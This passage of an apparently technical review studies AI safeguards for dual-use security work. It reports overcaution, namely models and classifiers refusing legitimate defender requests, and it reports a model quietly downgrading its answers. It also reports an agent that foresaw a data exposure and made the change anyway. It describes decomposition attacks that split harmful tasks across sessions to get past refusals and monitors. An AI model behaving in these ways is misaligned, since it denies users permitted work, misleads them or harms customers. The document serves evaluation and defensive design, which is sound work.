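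Guard models also miss many harmful combinations. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on harmful agent tasks made up of ordinary-looking steps. The models flagged fewer than 5% of the first steps and only 15–27% of the complete sequences. One of the four, the version of Qwen3Guard used for DecompBench, flagged 16% of the complete sequences. A "harmless" verdict from such a model shows that an automatic filter would let the request through, but a careful person might still object to it.

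Qwen3Guard flagged about 53 of the 1,522 parts. If each belonged to a different task, a fifth of the tasks would contain a part that looked harmful by itself. The models may therefore have refused some divided tasks because of one badly disguised part, which would make them look better at recognising harmful combinations than they were.

### What clearing the history does to the result

In DecompBench, an agent working on the fourth part of a task couldn't see the first three requests or its own answers to them. It could have examined the files left by earlier parts, but DecompBench doesn't measure whether it did. The fall in refusals therefore doesn't show that the models reason badly about combinations. The results describe a service where nobody can see the whole task and none of the cross-session detectors that researchers have proposed are in use.

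Dividing a task across sessions hides the history and leaves the goal unstated. Researchers could separate these two effects by also presenting the same parts in one conversation with the history kept. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refused 90% of whole tasks, 60% of tasks divided within one conversation, and 10% of tasks divided across sessions. Division alone would account for 30 points of the fall, and the missing history for the other 50. Better training might recover some of the 30 points, but recovering the 50 would require a system that connects the sessions.

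Isak and Dressman, who ran all three versions, suggest that a model recognises the goal most easily when one message contains the whole chain.

Dividing a task can also make it easier to carry out, because the agent has less to plan. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed about 21% of the whole tasks it didn't refuse, and about 33% of the divided ones. Some of this difference may come from which tasks it refused. The other six models refused too many whole tasks to allow the same comparison. The fall in refusals is therefore better evidence of weakened safeguards than the rise in completed attacks.

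Kothamasu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to stop it refusing. It refused none of the whole tasks but completed none of them either, so an attacker would need more than a model that doesn't refuse. However, they didn't give it the divided tasks. If it could complete those, the attacker wouldn't need a safer and more capable model.

The size of the drop depends heavily on how researchers build the tasks. The same team also tested three of the models on MT-AgentRisk, another collection of agent tasks that are split into parts.

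| Model | Test | Whole tasks refused | Divided tasks refused | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | DecompBench | 88.3% | 5.7% | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini | MT-AgentRisk | 46.0% | 24.4% | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DecompBench | 90.4% | 6.2% | 84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-AgentRisk | 54.5% | 19.5% | 35 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | DecompBench | 23.8% | 1.8% | 22 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | MT-AgentRisk | 20.3% | 7.4% | 13 |

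The researchers think DecompBench's whole tasks are more openly harmful and their parts more innocent. This difference makes it a clearer test of decomposition but doesn't show which collection is closer to what attackers send.

### MoCHA and conversations with a visible history

*MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, July 2025) tests whether coding models detect a harmful goal when the earlier requests are still in context. The benchmark covers 13 kinds of malware, including ransomware, and contains 3,601 conversations of up to five requests, along with thousands of single requests. The models only write code and don't act as agents.

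MoCHA labels each request in a conversation as benign, slightly suspicious, highly suspicious or malicious, based on everything requested so far. The four labels are about equally common, so about half of the requests come at a point where the conversation is highly suspicious or malicious. This makes MoCHA mainly a test of whether a model notices mounting evidence. It is less suitable for testing harmful combinations of entirely harmless parts, because its parts, unlike DecompBench's, were not independently checked.

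Averaged over two test sets of 200 items each, the commercial models' rejection rates ranged from 13.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 54.5% for Amazon Nova Pro. The openly available models' rates ranged from 2.5% for StableCode 3B to 49.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. The models generally did better on ransomware and other common malware than on rarer kinds such as logic bombs, which stay dormant until something triggers them.

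GPT-4o's rejection rate was 45 percentage points lower for conversations than for single requests, and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's was 54 points lower. Having the earlier turns in context evidently wasn't enough for these models to catch the harmful combinations. However, about half of the conversations also used wording designed to get past safeguards, so splitting the request across turns may not explain the entire drop.

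The models are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, and the latest dated version in the study is Mistral's Codestral from January 2025. These rejection rates therefore aren't good evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

Zhou and colleagues did not run the models' code. They counted any code or explanation that could help with a malicious task as a failure, even if incomplete. This reverses the bias in AgentHarm, where an incompetent model can look safe. In MoCHA, a small model that writes broken ransomware looks as dangerous as a large one that writes a working version. The rejection rates also don't show whether a model stopped at the right request. Pramod and colleagues used their harm window to test this kind of timing in monitors.

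Training on MoCHA's examples raised Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's average rejection rate from 49.0% to 79.8%, while its score on ordinary coding exercises barely changed, from 80.1% to 79.3%. Those exercises don't test whether the model has started to refuse legitimate requests, such as writing backup software.

More recent agents also have trouble using the information they can see. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that agents running on models such as GPT-5 mostly decided at the start whether a task was safe and didn't reconsider as it unfolded.

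Noticing the danger may not be enough either. In one V3AST-Bench trial, the model Kimi K3 was told to let anyone download a company's support files without logging in. It wrote that this would expose customers' sensitive data and considered pausing, but made the change anyway because it had standing instructions to work without asking for approval. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. A monitor that only helped the agent recognise harm would not have prevented the change in the first run.

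### Long projects and legitimate products

DecompBench's longest task has nine parts, and MoCHA's longest conversations have five requests. A real software project can involve hundreds of requests over several months, most of them unrelated to any harmful function. A monitor then has more evidence, but it can also miss more of it. Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of parts and the rate of completed attacks, but only one task had nine parts, so the finding can't be extended to long projects.

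Both teams wrote their requests in advance. A real attacker can reword a request after a refusal, so the tests may understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The V3AST-Bench researchers warn that this could skew results in either direction, since an agent might become more cautious if it thought the test was about safety and more reckless if it thought it was about getting work done.

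Neither test includes legitimate products built from the same functions as the attacks, which is the most important omission for dual-use functions. A model that refused every request involving encryption would score very well on the ransomware tasks. MT-AgentRisk comes closer because it pairs each harmful conversation with a harmless one that uses the same tools, according to *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026). But tools such as a terminal or a database are much broader than a function that deletes backups, and measuring wrongful refusals requires separate test sets.

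A better test for ransomware would pair an extortion program with a backup product that encrypts files, deletes old copies and starts when the computer does. The tester would run each finished program in an isolated environment, then check whether the files' owner could restore them using only what the owner has. To pass, an assistant or monitor would have to stop the extortion project and help complete the backup product.

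The designers would need to put the evidence that distinguishes the projects where the system could find it, such as in how the key is stored.

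## Measuring wrongful refusals in security work

A test of only harmful tasks can't show how much a model's caution hinders legitimate users, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's classifiers flagged harmful examples so reliably that they reached the top of the scale. Anthropic also warns there that these classifiers will block some benign work. To measure how much, a tester needs a separate set of requests that the model should accept.

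The basic measure is

wrongful refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests.

CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests that Meta published in 2024, was an early attempt to measure how often models wrongly refuse requests, which it called the false refusal rate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) points out that those tests used synthetic tasks, and instead studies requests from people defending live systems.

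### Refusals at a student cyber-defence competition

At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell and colleagues at the company Scale AI analysed 2,390 exchanges from the competition, each with one request and one answer. The students had permission to defend the systems, so the researchers treated every refusal as wrongful.

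The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, though the differences between kinds of request may have persisted.

| Kind of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
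| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Contains an offensive term | 30.5% |
| Contains no offensive term | 11.2% |
| Claims authorisation or a defensive role | 21.8% |
| Makes no such claim | 11.6% |

System hardening comes first, which is odd because attackers have little use for it. The researchers sorted requests by keyword in a fixed order, so a request about hardening a server against ransomware would count as malware analysis.

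The offensive terms were eleven words such as "exploit" and "payload". Models refused requests containing them 2.72 times as often as other requests. Campbell and colleagues compared different requests rather than two versions of the same one, though they call the other requests "semantically equivalent". Students who wrote "exploit" may also have asked for riskier things, so the ratio doesn't show that the words themselves caused the refusals.

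Offensive words also explain few of the refusals. The percentages imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained at least one of the eleven words, and that the models refused about 36 of those. Roughly seven-eighths of all refusals were therefore for requests that contained none of the words.

Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier given only information about offensive terms and claims of authorisation ranked a random refused request above a random answered one 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. One given vectors representing each request's overall meaning did so 83% of the time. They infer that the models refuse requests that resemble harmful content. The result fits that explanation, but the classifier didn't measure how close any request was to harmful material, so it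 might have learned to recognise particular topics instead.

### Claims of permission

Requests that claimed permission were refused almost twice as often as others, which again might reflect what the students were asking for. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove the claims from the refused requests but keep the technical content. The refusal rate for the whole group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

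This is better evidence than the correlation because it compares versions of the same request, but it is still weak. Only about 130 requests included such a claim, so the fall amounts to about ten refusals. The researchers reworded only the requests that the models had already refused, so the rate could fall but not rise. A model may answer the same request differently on a second try, and some of the ten might have succeeded without rewording. Sending the refused requests again unchanged would have shown how many, but the researchers report no such control.

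In the paper's one printed example, the rewording changed more than the claim. A student wanted a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, to train a team for a competition. The new version gave the purpose as improving the users' own skills. The example also shows that some of the "defensive" requests were for attack tools, and some caution was reasonable from a model that had no information about the competition.

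The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that included both an offensive term and a claim of permission. That figure appears to be based on about ten requests.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. That suspicion could be reasonable in ordinary traffic, where some people who claim permission are lying. Every request in this study came from a defender, so the results show how suspicion hinders legitimate work but not how much harm it prevents.

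Newer models may instead help too readily. The attackers whose logs Cisco Talos read in 2026 usually got help by saying they had permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions for vetted users, was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

### Counting refusals by their wording

Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, including apologies, references to policy and warnings that something "could be used for" harm. This method could count an answer as a refusal when the model gave such a warning but still helped.

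To check the method, three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. The phrase search counted 100 of them as refusals and the researchers counted 70. They agreed on 160 answers, so the search must have wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed five refusals.

The researchers conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but this may be wrong for the overall rate. The search flagged half of the sample but only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample overrepresents flagged answers. If the sample's error rates also apply to the full set, about 189 of the 291 flagged answers (65%) were real refusals, as were about 105 of the 2,099 unflagged answers (5%). The total would be 294, almost the same as the 291 the researchers reported. Five missed refusals in the sample are too few for a firm estimate, but enough to cast doubt on the upper bound.

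Errors that cancel out in the total can still distort comparisons between groups. For example, an answer about an attack tool is more likely to contain a warning. If warnings were miscounted as refusals, requests with offensive security terms would appear to be refused more often than they were.

The study also doesn't show whether refusals did any damage. The researchers describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result. They also argue, without testing it, that refusals would hurt autonomous agents more than people, because a person can reword a request while an agent might stop working and report the task as complete.

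### Refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic tests its models as coding agents on 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, which are dual-use or benign, running each ten times. The permitted requests include testing websites for vulnerabilities and analysing the output of a penetration test. In a separate test, Anthropic measures how often its models refuse benign requests on sensitive subjects of all kinds, in seven languages.

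| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Dual-use and benign coding requests completed | Benign requests on sensitive subjects refused on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 0.59% |

Opus 5 completed the most legitimate coding work but refused the smallest share of malicious requests. Mythos 5 refused the same share of malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and completed more of the legitimate ones. The first result suggests a trade-off between the two kinds of error, but the second suggests that a better model can apparently reduce one without increasing the other.

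The sample of coding requests is small. A model that always failed one of the 61 permitted requests and always completed the other 60 would score 98.4%, the same as Mythos 5.1.

These figures also leave out the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its models, which account for most of what a security professional would notice. Anthropic wants the model itself to help test websites for vulnerabilities, but Fable's classifiers block penetration testing. When they block a security request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. A user of Fable 5.1 could therefore have far more trouble than the 98.4% suggests.

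To measure the classifiers' effect on real traffic, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This test is closer to real use, but it probably misses some of the hardest cases. For example, a backup project whose software also protects itself from tampering might not count as purely defensive. The sample also leaves out people who had stopped using Claude for security work because of earlier blocks.

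*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the newest figures, from November 2026. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the new classifiers still stop the same harmful requests, then at least about 60% of the earlier cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary. Neither percentage measures the share of legitimate requests that Fable 5.2 still blocks.

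OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needless caveats. OpenAI made this comparison across sensitive subjects in general, without its system-level safeguards.

In OpenAI's tests, verified access sharply raised the share of security tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed. But OpenAI restricts those tasks on purpose, so the increase reflects that policy more than wrongful refusals.

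### Complaints from security professionals

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, security researchers quickly complained. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Security researcher Matt Suiche said asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, had routine incident response and forensic work rerouted to an older model, according to a CSO article reposted on longform.social.

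These reports come from individuals in the first days after release, so they can't establish a rate of wrongful refusals. But they do describe work that Anthropic didn't mean to block, since it lists secure coding, incident response and news about cyber activity among the benign uses of Fable 5.

Anthropic had expected some of this. In the launch announcement, which CyberScoop quoted, the company called its safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and promised to reduce false positives. It also said that fewer than 5% of sessions would fall back to the older model. That average could still allow a much higher rate for a small group. If security professionals accounted for a hypothetical 2% of sessions, the classifiers could block every one of those sessions and the overall rate could still be well below 5%.

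Some of the wrongful blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably benign. The margin reduces the chance that a harmful request will get through, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government restricted access to the model after learning of it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so ordinary programmers faced more false alarms even though attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

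Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic promised some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1.

OpenAI warned users in advance that it expected Astra's safeguards to mistake some legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that the safeguards may slow, pause or end a task, even one unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex can review the flagged action before work continues, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops, so an unattended backup job could fail overnight.

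### Which blocks count as mistakes

A developer can count a block as wrongful only when it breaks the developer's own policy, or whenever it stops legitimate work. The two counts differ a great deal for dual-use functions. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on a use that the classifier isn't meant to stop. Blocking a penetration tester who has a signed contract from the system's owner therefore isn't a false positive if the classifier is meant to stop that use.

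| Legitimate work | Anthropic's category for Fable 5 | Would Anthropic count a block as a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking malware apart to see how it works | Benign | Yes |
| Testing encryption protocols for research | Low-risk dual use | Not necessarily, since it may fall within the safety margin |
| Showing a client that an intruder could survive a restart | High-risk dual use | No |
| Disguising a program's code to protect it from copying | Prohibited | No |

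The last row affects the whole copy-protection industry, which disguises code (obfuscation) and keeps programs compressed or encrypted until they are run (packing) so that customers can't easily remove the protection. Anthropic prohibits both techniques as ways of evading security software. A classifier that blocks a copy-protection company may therefore be following the policy exactly and still be refusing legitimate work.

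The developer's policy may be right, since malware uses the same techniques as legitimate security tools. But a test that scores a model only against that policy would leave out the legitimate work the policy blocks. Testers should publish separate counts of the classifier's errors and of legitimate requests refused under the policy.

### Weaker help without a refusal

A model can also give a legitimate user worse help without refusing. Fortune (2026) reported that, hours after Fable 5's release, researchers found a paragraph in its 319-page system card saying the model would quietly downgrade its answers to requests about advanced AI development. Those requests weren't about security, but the same method could be used on any subject. Users would have had no refusal to report and might have blamed their own instructions. After a backlash, Anthropic revised the system card to say that these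 safeguards were no longer different in kind from the model's other safeguards.

Rerouting to an older model is more open, because Anthropic tells users when it happens. It still doesn't appear in a simple count of refusals, because the user gets an answer, but it does affect the quality of the work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) noted that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, than Mythos 5.1, which shares the same underlying model. Citing a footnote in Anthropic's results, paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to security.

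Text the user didn't write can also trigger a reroute. In a test of prompt injection, roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8. A programmer could therefore get a weaker model because a stranger added a malicious file to the project.

The phrase search that Campbell and colleagues used would probably miss most answers that give weakened help. They meant to include vague answers that avoid practical detail, but their phrases match apologies and warnings, which an answer that confidently supplies incomplete code does not contain.

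This kind of failure is especially dangerous in backup software. If an assistant refuses to write a restore function, the developer can get one elsewhere, but may not discover that a function the assistant did write fails on large archives until a customer has lost the originals. The tester has to run the software to notice the failure.

### Legitimate projects for a better test

A test for dual-use software needs other legitimate projects besides a backup product, each containing a whole suspicious combination of functions. Requests for encryption alone are too easy, because most models will accept them.

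| Project | Functions that look suspicious together | What the finished product must do |
|---|---|---|
| Backup service | Encrypts archives, deletes expired copies and starts with the computer | Restore an old file for its owner and keep the newest copy when it deletes others |
| Folder encryption | Replaces files with encrypted copies and keeps keys away from other programs | Let the owner recover the files with a recovery key, and keep other people out |
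| Copy protection | Disguises its code and detects tampering | Run for a paying customer, tell the customer what it does and uninstall cleanly |
| Endpoint protection (security software on each computer) | Starts early, watches other programs and resists being shut down | Block a harmless test file and let an administrator remove it |

Real projects would make better test material than invented ones. Open-source programs often have public records of each change, which a tester could turn into a series of requests in the original order. Steinberg and Gal similarly used changes from well-known projects to measure false alarms. The tester should prefer recent projects, because a model may have memorised older ones.

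The requests should also span many sessions, as they would in a real company. A monitor with a capability inventory might accept a developer's first 50 requests and raise an alarm at the next, which a test of single requests would miss.

Even a low refusal rate matters over a long project. If a model refuses each request with probability q, and refusals are independent, the chance of at least one refusal in n requests is

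1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Fable 5.1 refuses 0.34% of benign requests about sensitive subjects. At that rate, a project with 200 requests would have a 49% chance of at least one refusal if refusals were independent. They probably cluster, so fewer projects would be affected but some would have several refusals. Testers should therefore report the share of projects that hit a refusal as well as the share of requests refused.

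They should also score whether the assistant finishes a working product. To separate the effect of safeguards from ordinary inability, they could run the same project with and without the safeguards:

loss from safeguards = completion rate without them − completion rate with them.

Comparing Fable and Mythos on Terminal-Bench, for example, would catch open refusals, reroutes and silently weakened code, as long as the weakening came from safeguards that are switched off in one version. If training had made the model itself hold back, both versions would fail and the loss would look like zero. A tester could check for this by giving the model equally difficult work, such as moving a database, that involves no suspicious functions.

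The test should include several versions of each project, some claiming authorisation and some not. Each version should run more than once unchanged, to provide the control that the rewording experiment lacked. The number of projects also matters, because a model that completes 61 out of 61 legitimate projects could still have a true failure rate of nearly 5% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row.

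Published tests already contain parts of this design. V3AST-Bench scores whether agents complete harmless counterparts of risky tasks. Sun, Zhao and colleagues collected harmless requests for components that attacks also need. Campbell and colleagues used requests from real defenders, and Anthropic scores completion on permitted security tasks. None of the four follows the development of a legitimate backup or copy-protection product over many sessions and then checks whether the finished software works.

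Developers would need to run such a test alongside their tests of harmful tasks whenever they change a safeguard. For example, outside testers at Trajectory Labs obtained working attacks in four sessions by combining a weaker model's help with defensive or educational answers from Fable 5.1. Anthropic's policy allows those answers, and a classifier strict enough to block them would also block answers to many defenders.

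## Setting alarm thresholds when misuse is rare

A monitor can do well on a benchmark and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does. Take a monitor with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 10%, roughly what Pramod and colleagues measured for Gemma 4 with a plain prompt. Suppose a company uses it to judge 100,000 users, and assume for illustration that 10 of them are misusers.

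| | Misusers | Legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged | About 9 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | About 1 | 89,991 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is right. If the company blocked everyone the monitor flagged, it would lock out a tenth of its customers to stop nine people.

The general formula for precision, where π is the share of users who are misusers, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, is

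precision = π × r ÷ (π × r + (1 − π) × f).

For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.01%. Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 10 misusers but still flagged 10% of everyone else would be right only once in 1,000 flags.

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produced a million log entries a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarms.

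*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attacks that, like the BitLocker attacks, use a computer's own tools. The detector raised far more false alarms than its developers expected, and they later traced the excess to the rarity of real attacks.

### Why F1 from a balanced test doesn't carry over

Precision depends on how common misuse is, so F1 does too. On a test set that was half harmful, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 90% and an F1 score of 92%. Among the 100,000 users, the same monitor with the same threshold has an F1 score of about 0.2%. Magnet's F1 score of 84% also came from a test that appears to have been about half harmful, so it can't be used to predict how often Magnet's alarms would be right in a real service.

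A balanced test can even rank the wrong monitor higher. The table compares the monitor from the example with an invented one that misses more misuse but raises far fewer false alarms.

| | Monitor from the example | Invented alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| F1 when half the cases are harmful | 92% | 75% |
| F1 with 10 misusers in 100,000 | 0.2% | 10% |
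| Flags for each misuser caught | About 1,065 | About 18 |

For this reason, Pramod and colleagues reported recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead of F1. A company can combine these figures with its own estimate of how common misuse is. They also warned that their monitors' good scores are not evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper also calculates how several detectors would perform if attackers hijacked only 2% of agent runs. One detector scored a random attacked run above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but only 7.6% of its alarms would be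 correct at that rate. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. Running on a version of Llama 3.3, it caught 90% of hijacked runs and flagged 17% of harmless ones. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% and flagged only 4%. At a 2% attack rate, the change of model would raise its precision from about 10% to 32%.

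### How false flags accumulate

False flags add up over many sessions, just as refusals do over a long project. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate sessions and its errors are independent. The chance that a legitimate user with 200 sessions gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep that chance below 1%, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005% per session.

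Real errors aren't independent, because whatever caused the monitor's error in one session is often still there in the next. Encryption and deletion come up every week for somebody who writes backup software but may never come up for somebody who writes a recipe website. In the experiments by Abbasi and colleagues, the detector with 7.6% precision flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

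False flags can fall unevenly across users. Suppose that developers of backup and security tools account for 1% of legitimate sessions, and that a monitor flags 40% of their sessions but only 0.1% of everybody else's. The average is still about 0.5%, but these developers receive about four-fifths of the false flags. Over 200 sessions, one of them can expect about 80 flags, while any other user has an 18% chance of at least one.

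Repeated flags are weaker evidence of misuse when they share a cause. Suppose a monitor flags 94% of a misuser's sessions and 10% of a legitimate user's. If its errors were independent across sessions, each flag would multiply the odds of misuse by 9.4, so five flags in five sessions would raise them from about 1 to 10,000 to about 7 to 1. But if the monitor flags a developer of backup software each time for the same encryption library, the later flags add almost nothing to the first, and a system that only counts flags would greatly overestimate the odds of misuse.

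*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for waiting before responding to alarms, instead of acting on every one. If the action is reversible, waiting gives a company time to gather other kinds of evidence, such as whether owners can restore their files.

### Messages, sessions and accounts

A company also has to decide whether to apply the monitor to messages, sessions or accounts, because the same false-positive rate has very different effects at each level. The table assumes 100,000 users, each with 200 sessions of 20 messages.

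| Unit | Number judged | False flags at a rate of 0.1% | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 400 million | About 400,000 | Stopping one dangerous action before it happens |
| Session | 20 million | About 20,000 | Recognising a task that someone divided within one conversation |
| Account | 100,000 | About 100 | Recognising components that someone collected over many sessions |

Judging accounts produces the fewest false flags, but a false-flag rate of 0.1% may be much harder to achieve when the monitor must assess 200 sessions at once. Each mistake is also more serious, because it can affect everything the user does. If the monitor judges sessions instead, and each of the 10 misusers has only one harmful session, harmful sessions are 200 times rarer among sessions than misusers are among users, and precision falls accordingly.

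A company might use message-level flags to pause irreversible actions and account-level evidence to decide whether someone should lose access.

Sometimes a threshold applies to a whole organisation. *Cybersecurity checks* explains what happens when suspicious activity through OpenAI's API passes a threshold. If a business gives each of its customers a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the customer responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may cut off the entire business. A company that sells a coding tool to 500 developers without giving them separate identifiers could lose its access because of one of them.

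### Choosing the threshold

A company should set the threshold on harmless traffic that is separate from the test data, since choosing it on the test data made the monitors' timing look too good in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless cases with no false flags. DecomposedHarm has only 583 harmless agent tasks, so a monitor that flagged none of them could only be shown to have a rate below about 0.5%. Testers can use benchmarks of this size to compare monitors, but not to establish that one is accurate enough to block people automatically.

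The scoring scale can also limit how low the false alarm rate can go, as it did for Gemma with some prompts. If one harmless task in 100 gets the maximum score, the company can't get the rate below 1% without changing the monitor.

A threshold set on one kind of work can fail on another. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds on training data, then tested the detectors on kinds of work, such as banking or coding, whose tools were not in that data. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%, depending on the kind of work. Resetting the threshold with 200 unlabelled runs lowered the average rate to 22–31%, but when only 2% of runs were attacks, another detector reset the same way caught only 12–27% of them. A coding service should therefore recheck its thresholds when its agents get new tools. It should also measure false positives separately for people who write backup, copy-protection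 and security software.

### Staged screening

A company can act on weak alarms without blocking thousands of people if the first alarm only triggers a better check. In the opening example, the monitor flagged about 10,008 users. Suppose a second, more expensive check catches 90% of the misusers among them and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate users. About 8 misusers and 100 legitimate users remain, so one flagged user in 13 is a misuser instead of one in 1,000. This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and the second check can't catch misusers the first one missed.

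*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system was not designed for ransomware or other cybersecurity misuse.

The cheap check is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the internal states that the protected model produces anyway. The probe screens every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the answer together with the request. The system then combines the two scores:

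final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The researchers ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system's judgements don't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the refusal rate was 0.05% of queries, so roughly 99 out of 100 exchanges the probe passed on caused no refusal.

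Screening in stages also saves computing. If the cheap check costs a, the expensive one costs b, and the cheap one passes on a share e of exchanges, then

average cost per exchange = a + e × b.

In an earlier version, the first check was a small language model that used about a third as much computing as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. On average, the two checks together therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computing needed to run the second check on everything. Replacing the small model with the probe, which uses almost no computing, lowers that figure to about 0.055, a reduction close to the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system needed about a fortieth of the computing of a design in which one classifier read every exchange, although newer models and other engineering improvements contributed to that saving. According to Anthropic's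 *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

Anthropic also compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the first generation's 0.38%. The improvement looks smaller in the paper's own comparison, where the researchers' later implementation of the old design had a refusal rate of 0.073%. These rates don't show how many of the refusals were correct.

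The newer design resisted attacks despite its low refusal rate. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. The older design was vulnerable to attackers who scattered pieces of a harmful question through a codebase and asked the model to reassemble it. Reading the request and the answer together makes these attacks easier to catch, but it doesn't connect requests from separate sessions.

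### Why cybersecurity is a harder case

Few people have an everyday reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but many programmers need to encrypt files and delete old copies. A staged system for cybersecurity will therefore receive many more legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones than a system for weapons will. Even for weapons, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than did the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues compared it with.

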